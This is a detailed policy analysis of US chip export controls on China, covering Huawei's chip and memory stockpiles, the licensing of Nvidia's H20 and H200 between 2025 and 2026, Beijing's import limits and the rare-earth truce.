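Huawei had a year to stockpile chips, partly because the listing had a gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC used American equipment, but at first that alone did not bring its chips under the licence requirement. By the end of 2019 Huawei's inventory of chips and other components was worth 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion), according to Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020). The inventory had grown by 73.4 percent that year, while revenue grew by 19.1 percent.

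BIS also issued a temporary licence that mainly allowed companies to keep existing Huawei networks and devices running. It did not let Huawei buy chips for new products. Rural American phone companies needed the licence because up to a quarter of them used Huawei equipment. BIS kept extending it for short periods. One extension, in the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran from mid-February to 1 April.

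The licence lapsed in August 2020. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that repeated short extensions had burdened both industry and government, and kept only a permission for cybersecurity work. Many users of the Chinese equipment already in place were American, so both Washington and Huawei needed time to adjust.

### The 2020 rules

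On 15 May 2020 BIS closed the gap for chips that Huawei had designed by requiring foreign factories that used American equipment to get a licence to supply them. Factories could still ship chips already in production that day for another 120 days. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* said this was to spare foreign factories an immediate loss, but the exemption also gave Huawei four more months of deliveries.

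The exemption depended on when production had begun, so Huawei could not use the 120 days to place new orders. The week before the announcement, it placed a $700 million order with TSMC, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductors, Huawei's 'Brief Boom' Special*. Since late 2019, TSMC had also been raising its output of Huawei's Tiangang chips, which go into 5G base stations. It shipped more than 2 million before the cut-off, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral.

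The May rule still let Huawei buy chips designed by other companies, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. On 17 August BIS extended the licence requirement to these chips and gave factories 28 days to ship what they had already started making. One company had asked BIS to lengthen the original exemption to six months to match the production cycle. BIS refused, noting that no other producer had asked for this. But it promised case-by-case review for products that could support only 4G or older networks.

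### How long Huawei's chips lasted

TSMC ran out of time to complete Huawei's order for its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9000. It delivered 8.8 million of the 15 million chips ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, discussed an estimate of about 10 million, or half a year's shipments, and pointed out that Huawei would also need every other part of the phone.

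Forecasts varied for how long Huawei's overall stock of phone chips would last. In June 2020, analysts told Caixin that the company's custom chips would meet its needs until the end of the year, while a Forrester analyst quoted by the Taipei Times (2020) said its high-end chips would last 12 to 18 months at most. In March 2021, a Counterpoint analyst expected the stock to run out by the middle of that year, about nine months after the cut-off, according to *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off* (Barrett, 2021). Huawei had stretched its supply by selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

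Huawei's phone sales suffered long before its chips ran out. Fortune (2020) reported that in August 2020 the head of Huawei's consumer business was already blaming a lack of chips for lower shipments. Growth in consumer sales fell from 45.1 percent in 2019 to 3.3 percent in 2020. A company that does not know when it will receive more chips has good reason to ration its stock. Huawei had also lost access to Google's apps in 2019, which hurt its foreign sales regardless of how many chips it had.

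Huawei's network business was better protected. The company had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips for one and a half to two years, according to a Nikkei report summarised in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). Its Tiangang chips would last through at least 2021. Carriers replace base stations less often than people replace phones, so older chips remain saleable for longer. Huawei won more than half of the 5G orders that Chinese state carriers placed in 2020.

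Huawei ran short of lesser components, and the Chinese substitutes could make its base stations use more power. The company promised to compensate the carriers for part of their electricity bills.

Huawei's cash flow fell by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion, which Barrett attributes to the rush to stockpile chips. CFR had suggested in 2019 that the company might have enough chips to try to wait out President Trump. When Trump left office in January 2021, the restrictions remained and Huawei had nearly run out of phone chips.

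### Chip dies and memory

Huawei also designs AI chips, called Ascend. To make one, a manufacturer packages one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the die and feeds it data. Thousands of short connections make HBM much faster than ordinary memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

The 2020 rules should have stopped TSMC from making Ascend dies for Huawei, but Huawei ordered them through shell companies. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million.

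Huawei obtained these dies by evading the controls, rather than by buying during a grace period or on rumours of new controls. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that limits advanced chip production largely to approved designers, but the rule could not affect the dies Huawei already had.

Huawei was able to stockpile memory largely because US rulemaking was slow. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the United States planned to restrict sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. BIS announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million HBM stacks, including 7 million in the month between announcement and enforcement. CSIS's industry sources said Huawei had stored enough HBM for at least a year of production.

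CSIS compared the episode to a government debating whether to launch a surprise attack and settling on "attacking without the surprise". The leak and the grace period probably both contributed to the sales. Four months of rumours gave Samsung and its customers time to arrange them, and the grace period let Samsung ship legally in December. Samsung was also eager to sell because it had largely failed to win orders from Western AI chipmakers.

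### Why the scarcest part sets the total

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies and, on the figures Patel and colleagues give, about eight stacks of memory. Some units fail during packaging. If D is the number of dies, H the number of memory stacks and s the share of packaged chips that work, then

finished chips = s × the smaller of D/2 and H/8

CSIS's sources put s at roughly 75 percent. The table applies this value to the two estimates of TSMC dies and to Patel and colleagues' total of 13 million memory stacks from all foreign suppliers. The last row adds an illustrative 2 million dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

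| Dies | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 million |
| 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| 4.9 million | 2.45 million | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |

In the first two rows, dies limit output, so more memory would not help. In the last row, memory is the limit, so SMIC's 2 million extra dies yield only about 130,000 more working chips and the other dies stay in storage. Actual production was more complicated because Huawei also used dies and memory in a simpler chip, the 910B.

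In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million Huawei 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they thought memory would limit Huawei's shipments to 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could produce only about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs.

This may have been too pessimistic about Huawei. A Bloomberg report summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Some restricted memory was also still reaching China. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, buyers were reportedly removing it from products whose makers had attached it loosely for that purpose. The newer Ascend 950 chip has since become Huawei's main product.

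The shortage affected diplomacy. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks China asked the United States to relax its memory controls. It did not ask for restored access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A licence for the scarcest part is worth the most to the buyer, because each delivery also lets the buyer use idle stocks of the other parts. By the same reasoning, offering more dies would have been a weak inducement once Huawei had more than it could use.

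### The rush for Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. It went on sale in the first half of 2024, when Chinese internet companies were already preparing for the United States to restrict it. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a republished Nikkei report, valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion.

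In April the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China now needed a licence. Nvidia therefore delivered fewer chips than customers had ordered, but some press reports have confused orders with deliveries. TechNode, for example, reported that the three companies had "secured" a million chips, but added that it was unclear whether all of them had arrived.

| Stage | Reported figure |
|---|---|
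| H20s shipped to China in 2024 | About 1 million |
| Rush orders from the three companies | About 1 million, worth over $12 billion |
| All Chinese orders, first quarter of 2025 | At least $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips |
| Delivered from the rush orders before the restriction | "Several billion" dollars' worth |
| In use by April 2025 | No reliable total |

The two order figures may include some of the same purchases, so adding them could count some orders twice. The larger figure comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, as cited in Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. Many of the orders in that figure were for a version with better memory.

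A million chips for $12 billion is $12,000 each. If "several billion" means $3–6 billion, Nvidia delivered roughly 250,000 to 500,000 of the chips in the rush orders, or a quarter to half of what the three companies wanted.

Just before Nvidia disclosed the restriction, IFP, an American think tank, had urged BIS to use a letter to stop the sales. IFP assumed that the whole $16 billion order had yet to ship, which was probably an overestimate given the deliveries Nikkei reported. Even so, halting most of the order would have been a large effect for a measure that the whole industry expected. Chinese companies had anticipated the restriction but not its exact timing, and it came weeks before their target delivery date. A public rule with a grace period of even two months could have let Nvidia ship much more.

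Nvidia also could not speed up deliveries the way Samsung had. IFP notes that Nvidia's manufacturing capacity was limited and other customers were competing for everything it could make. How much a buyer can stockpile therefore depends on the supplier's spare capacity as well as on advance warning of the controls.

The number of H20s in use by April is harder to establish. IFP inferred from Tencent's reports that the company had probably used H20s to train a large AI model. Tencent also needed more computing power from February, when it began adding AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its messaging app, WeChat.

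Caijing, a Chinese business publication, reported that ByteDance had built up a stock of chips worth about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) and sold some to Tencent and Alibaba, according to Chen. ByteDance called the report untrue. At $12,000 each, $13.7 billion would have bought more than 1.1 million H20s, which is more than the reported total for all of China in 2024. If the figure is right, it probably includes other chips.

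An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei that the Chinese companies were "very calm" after the restriction and had not changed their plans for new data centres. The companies may have wanted to sound calm, but they also had reason to be, because even if they received only half of their rush order, they had about six months' supply of new chips on top of those already running. The US changed its policy on the H20 again later that year.

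### Idle stock and working chips

Each phone Huawei sold took a processor out of its stock, so its inventory ran down much as Japan's oil reserve had, even though the processors themselves could work for years. ByteDance or Tencent, by contrast, can install an H20 in a data centre and keep using it.

This makes early buying cheaper for them. Suppose a company plans to install 10,000 chips a month for a year but receives all 120,000 in January. If it has the money, buildings and electricity to run them at once, it gets several extra months of work from most of the chips. If no restriction comes, it can buy less later. A company that leaves the chips in a warehouse pays for them early and gets no work from them, while new chips become about 60 percent faster in a year at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

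Nvidia sold the H800, an earlier chip for China, for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it in 2023. DeepSeek benefited from those sales, and according to IFP it trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. In 2025 a Hong Kong engineer told Nikkei that many large Chinese models still relied on H800s and H100s bought earlier.

Two Chinese chip companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American manufacturing tools in case the United States restricted them, but had too few customers to keep them all in use. CSIS's sources say the two companies agreed to sell the unused tools to SMIC in late 2024 and completed the sale in early 2025. SMIC could not have bought some of these tools directly from American companies, and legally moving them to its factory would have required a new American licence.

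Patel and colleagues found that two US allies, Japan and the Netherlands, often matched new American controls on chipmaking tools about six months late, or never. Chinese chipmakers also used these gaps to rush in orders for years' worth of equipment.

Manufacturing tools need a steady supply of replacement parts. In 2020 SMIC bought more than a year's worth of the parts that wear out, according to KrASIA, and worked with other Chinese chipmakers to store a shared reserve in a central warehouse.

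## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips for China, 2025–26

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which effectively banned them for about three months. It then agreed to license H20 sales, and in December it agreed to license sales of the H200, a much faster chip. By May 2026 it had approved sales of almost 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers. Few of these chips reached mainland China, because the Chinese government also controlled what its companies could import. Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

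### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 complied with existing US export limits, so the government needed a new licence requirement to stop its sale. Officials told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). They also restricted the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

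Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*. The company also wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments.

The administration reversed the ban in July. By early August the Commerce Department had begun issuing licences, as The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China* reported. That month Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of August that the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment.

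Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected H20 sales of $2–5 billion over the next three months if the restrictions eased. But Chinese officials worried that the chip might contain "backdoors" for remote access or control, which Nvidia denied. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) said Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the H20 after the Chinese government banned it on security grounds. H20 sales that quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

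### Approval of the H200

In October 2025 President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce. By November the Commerce Department was reviewing whether to approve H200 sales to China, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*. On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent.

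This was a much larger concession than allowing the H20. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold in the chip rules. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes it as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented Trump's announcement through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule moved some applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the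 United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

The exporter must also provide:

- evidence that China and Macau will receive, in total, no more than half as much of that model's computing power as American customers have received since it went on sale;
- a certification that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips;
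- confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that blacklisted organisations will not have remote access to them;
- a description of the buyer's physical security and of how it checks its own customers, with a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places;
- if the buyer rents out computing power, an assurance that it will not pass AI models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission;
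- test results from an independent American laboratory for every shipment.

The volume limit applies to all Chinese buyers of a chip model combined. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to American customers, China can receive at most 500,000. Nvidia had already moved most of its production to newer chips, so the American total was unlikely to grow much. The limit was therefore nearly fixed, and better relations would not raise it unless BIS changed the rule.

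The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, and must test it in the United States. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory. Since every shipment needs a certificate, BIS could probably also use this power to hold up deliveries under licences it had already issued.

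The conditions on remote access and trained models apply after delivery, when BIS relies heavily on buyers to comply. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and that two of the buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, had sent edits through the company. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

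The 25 percent charge comes from a separate measure, a tariff Trump imposed on 14 January on imports of chips in two narrow performance bands, which match the H200 and the MI325X. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists exemptions for chips that stay in the United States for uses such as data centres, research and repairs. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when a chip enters the country.

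The tariff affects chips bound for China because the licensing rule eases review only for exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to exports from other countries. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States, incur the tariff and pass the laboratory test before going on to China. The tariff is due before the exporter knows whether Chinese customs will admit the chip.

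### Licences requested and granted

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data covering December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had applied to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Arab News, *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*), or about 26 percent.

In the table, the approvals for each named buyer come from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* gives the size of Alibaba's request and reports that BIS approved the other three companies' requests in full. The row for other buyers is calculated from the totals.

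| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All others | About 2.25 million | About 608,000 |
| Total | 3.4 million | 879,868 |

According to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, the other applications included requests involving ByteDance and Tesla's Shanghai operations. BIS may still have been considering some of them in May, so it had not necessarily refused licences for all the chips it had not approved.

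The Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military does not explain why Alibaba received so small a share. Tencent had been on that list since January 2025 but got everything it asked for. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences. (It had also named the three briefly in February, before withdrawing the list.)

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said BIS had approved sales to two fake companies that American officials believed were fronts for smuggling. The committee said every application had rated the risk of diversion as "low". *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative American outlet RedState, also cites a New York Times investigation in which reporters visited the listed offices of two companies named as installers and found them empty. If these accounts are right, BIS relied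 too much on what exporters certified about their customers. Nvidia said its approvals carried "strict conditions and limited volumes".

### What Nvidia shipped

Approval of a licence does not mean that the goods were shipped. In 2021, the same committee released data on licences worth almost $103 billion for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. BIS said such data was not enough to show what the two companies had received, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

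RedState reviewed the 2026 records and found that no approved sale in them had shipped. After the records were released, Nvidia said it had "since stopped" shipping H200s to China, which implies that it had started. The two accounts can both be true because the records end in May and deliveries began later.

| Date | Evidence of shipments to China |
|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | Nvidia reports none of its Hopper data-centre chips, the family that includes the H200 |
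| To 11 May | No approved sale in the committee's records has shipped |
| May–July | Sales are below 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have received about 10,000 H200s each |
| August–25 October | Sales reach $2.4 billion |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped |

The February–April entry comes from BeInCrypto's *U.S. AI Chip Export Clampdown Likely to Pressure Nvidia and AMD Shares*. The information on the August deliveries comes from a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Eastland and Ford give both sales figures and describe the $2.4 billion as H200 revenue, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure covers all licensed Hopper products.

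Chinese customers had bought perhaps 125,000 H200s by late October, about a seventh of the number BIS had approved by May. This estimate uses the price of about $27,000 that Nvidia had planned to charge them, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report based on Reuters. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. Nvidia's total revenue in the previous quarter was $96.2 billion, so 1 percent of its data-centre revenue was less than $960 million, or 36,000 chips. Large discounts would raise the estimate, and sales of other Hopper products would lower it.

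Many more chips had reached Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were waiting in early November, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia had just reported, so it had probably not yet booked most of them as sold. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should have needed a US licence to get there.

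### A second permission, from Beijing

A Chinese company buying H200s needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments, and Chinese approval was harder to get. By contrast, a Japanese oil buyer in 1941 needed two approvals from the US, one for the oil and one for the payment.

Chinese officials began discussing limits as soon as Trump announced the sales. The country's planning agency and its industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each purchase. In January, the same month as the American rule, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

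ServerNews reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, against about 700,000 in Nvidia's stock, so weak demand was not the obstacle to sales. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight of the chips for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier.

The government loosened its limits slightly in the summer. CNA cites a July report that companies could get H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running the models. The planning agency had to approve each purchase. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their American allowance of up to 100,000 chips each in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

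The inequality in the first section treats the buyer as a single decision-maker who values deliveries at V. In this case, V was high for companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, as the prices suggest, but lower for the Chinese government, because each large purchase also took business from Chinese chipmakers and left China more exposed to the next American restriction. American officials could not expect much diplomatic benefit from licences that the Chinese government was reluctant to let its companies use.

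Nvidia could not predict the outcome either. In August 2026 it told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, but it then sold $2.4 billion of them there.

### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company itself had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive the previous week after revelations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies.

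She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. But a researcher at Georgetown University pointed out that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The halt therefore cost Nvidia less than one would expect from the number of approved chips.

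On 16 November, the day before Kress's statement, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips through data centres abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported in *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

BIS still defended its H200 approvals, saying that the January rule had added significant security requirements. By 1 December Huang was chief executive again, and he told members of Congress in written remarks that Nvidia should be able to sell to China within national security limits (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Two days later he appeared before a Senate committee that was more interested in smuggling. The chairman opened the hearing by saying national security had been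 "jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

### Would sales make China dependent?

Huang argues that chip sales keep Chinese developers on American technology, whereas bans push them towards Chinese suppliers. Part of the appeal is CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Chinese companies prefer to anything their own chipmakers offer, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Trump similarly justified allowing the H200 by saying it would reduce demand for Chinese chips, as Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reported. Huawei would then have fewer customers and less money to develop better chips.

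Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argues that selling chips would instead boost China's chip industry. Both men have commercial interests in the answer, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese AI developers who would use the chips.

The events of 2026 support Huang's view of Chinese companies, which were still unwilling to do without Nvidia after four years of American controls. They wanted far more H200s than they could get, and they also ordered more than 3 million units of the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia product that met American export limits. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices.

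The argument is much weaker when applied to the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already had a policy of technological self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies catch up. Chinese officials rationed the H200 in this way, admitting some for training, where Chinese chips were weaker, and reserving other work for domestic suppliers. Under such a policy, American chips are used until Chinese ones can replace them, so they take few customers from Huawei and may help Chinese AI companies while domestic chips are scarce.

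Conditional licensing also conflicts with dependence, because it works by making supplies uncertain, and Chinese companies will rely on Nvidia most if they expect steady supplies for years. Within nine months of 2025, Washington banned the H20 indefinitely, allowed it again for a share of the revenue, and then approved a chip several times more powerful. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the next change might be another ban. Liu and Yang's finding that countries rearrange their trade when relations worsen suggests that planners do draw such conclusions.

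Even if China depended on Nvidia, it would need the company mainly for additional chips, because those already installed would keep working after a ban. A supplier that sells chips for several years to gain influence may leave the buyer with enough of them to wait out a dispute.

### Computing power and revenue

Opponents of the sales mainly worry about how China would use the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, cited a Justice Department description of the H200 as "integral to modern military applications" in a letter covered by Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. The administration answered such concerns by pointing to the rule's ban on military users. But Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military had bought H200s the month before, despite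 being on an American blacklist.

The approved quantity was also large by Chinese standards. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to ship 805,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. BIS approved slightly more than that for China in about five months, and nearly all of them were presumably faster than Huawei's. If China had admitted them all, it could have had more than twice as many AI chips in a year as Huawei alone was expected to supply.

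John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed a compromise in July 2025 that would keep the export limit just ahead of the best chip China could make in large numbers. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving China a chip much better than its own. He objected to the H20 because it exceeded that level, especially in memory.

Moolenaar's proposal addresses the performance of each chip better than China's total computing power. If Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, importing chips of the same standard still adds to that total. He expected SMIC to make only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies would deploy over 14 million AI processors. The SMIC figure was probably too low, since Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC, but production clearly limited what Chinese companies could buy. A performance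 limit would need a volume limit as well, like the one in the January rule.

Revenue was a stronger argument for selling to China in 2025 than it is now. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year, and before the H20 ban China provided 12.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. If the sales stopped, the US government would also lose its 25 percent share of them, a small sum at this volume. By Hirschman's reasoning, an American threat to stop the trade is more believable when the seller would lose little, but the threat now also covers little trade.

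### Summits, lobbying and security reviews

The record only partly supports the idea that licensing followed relations between the two governments, loosening after successful talks and tightening after quarrels.

| Change | State of relations | Lobbying or domestic pressure | Security reason or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Tariff war under way | Calls in Washington for a ban | Risk of use in a supercomputer |
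| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Trade talks under way | Huang persuaded Trump | No new finding announced |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Truce agreed in October | Months of lobbying by Huang | Commerce Department reviewed the policy in November; review of applications followed the announcement |
| Overseas data-centre rule, November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting three days later | Scandal at Nvidia; pressure from Congress | Chinese use of chips abroad |

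The H20 decisions are hard to explain by security alone. The chip had not changed between April and July, and according to Moolenaar, the evidence that Chinese companies might be using it in supercomputers had grown. Observer credits Huang with persuading Trump. Reuters reported that the US had begun issuing licences two days after Huang saw Trump in August, which seems to support this, but Fortune dates the first licences to July. If so, the meeting cannot have started them, though it may have helped with the rest.

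Diplomacy and lobbying both favoured allowing H200 sales to China, and their effects are impossible to separate. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries Reuters reporting, describes a special arrangement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says Huang and Trump brokered it. Warren and Meeks asked the administration for the text of any agreement between the governments. Trump's public reasons were mostly domestic, including American jobs and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

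Conditional licensing requires a concession to be tied to the other side's conduct. If China gave nothing specific in return for the H200, it could not know what conduct would preserve the licences or end them. Soviet leaders had a similar problem with the pipeline sanctions, because American officials gave several incompatible reasons for them.

The Commerce Department was considering H200 sales in November, before Trump announced them, but officials began to examine licence applications only in mid-December, about a week after his announcement. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. BIS had still approved only about a quarter of the requested chips by May, so the review may have limited quantities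 even after Trump had settled the policy.

In November 2026, BIS tightened controls by publishing its data-centre rule while Trump was on his way to meet Xi in Shenzhen, a week after Chinese officials had warned against further chip limits. A government using licences mainly to improve relations would probably have waited. The scandal at Nvidia and the anger in Congress explain the timing better.

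Congress may also reduce the President's freedom to change the rules, as it did with satellites in 1998. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's chip export bill (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require BIS to notify Congress 30 days before issuing a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The President could still stop sales immediately, but could not reward a Chinese concession with new licences until the 30 days had passed.

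## The US–China truce over rare earths and company blacklists, 2025–27

American manufacturers were waiting for Chinese licences to import rare-earth magnets while American officials were deciding which Nvidia chips China could buy. In the autumn of 2025 both governments widened their export controls, then agreed within weeks to suspend the new rules for a year. They later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China did not suspend the rare-earth licensing it had introduced in April 2025, so it could still decide how much each foreign company received.

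### Seven elements under licence

Rare earths are 17 chemical elements that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, notes that separation can involve hundreds of chemical stages. Rare earths are most valuable in permanent magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missile guidance. Most of these magnets contain neodymium, and manufacturers add dysprosium to those that must work at high temperatures, such as those in car motors. Until 2025 there was very little commercial production of dysprosium outside China.

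On 4 April 2025 China announced export licence requirements, effective immediately, for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. China's Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers the metals, their alloys and compounds, and magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they check what is in it. Neodymium was not on the list, so car makers could still buy ordinary magnets without a licence but needed one for the heat-resistant kind.

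China introduced the requirement in response to President Trump's new tariffs, but it applied to exports to every country. Car makers were among the first to run short. In May, China sent the United States only 46.4 tonnes of magnets.

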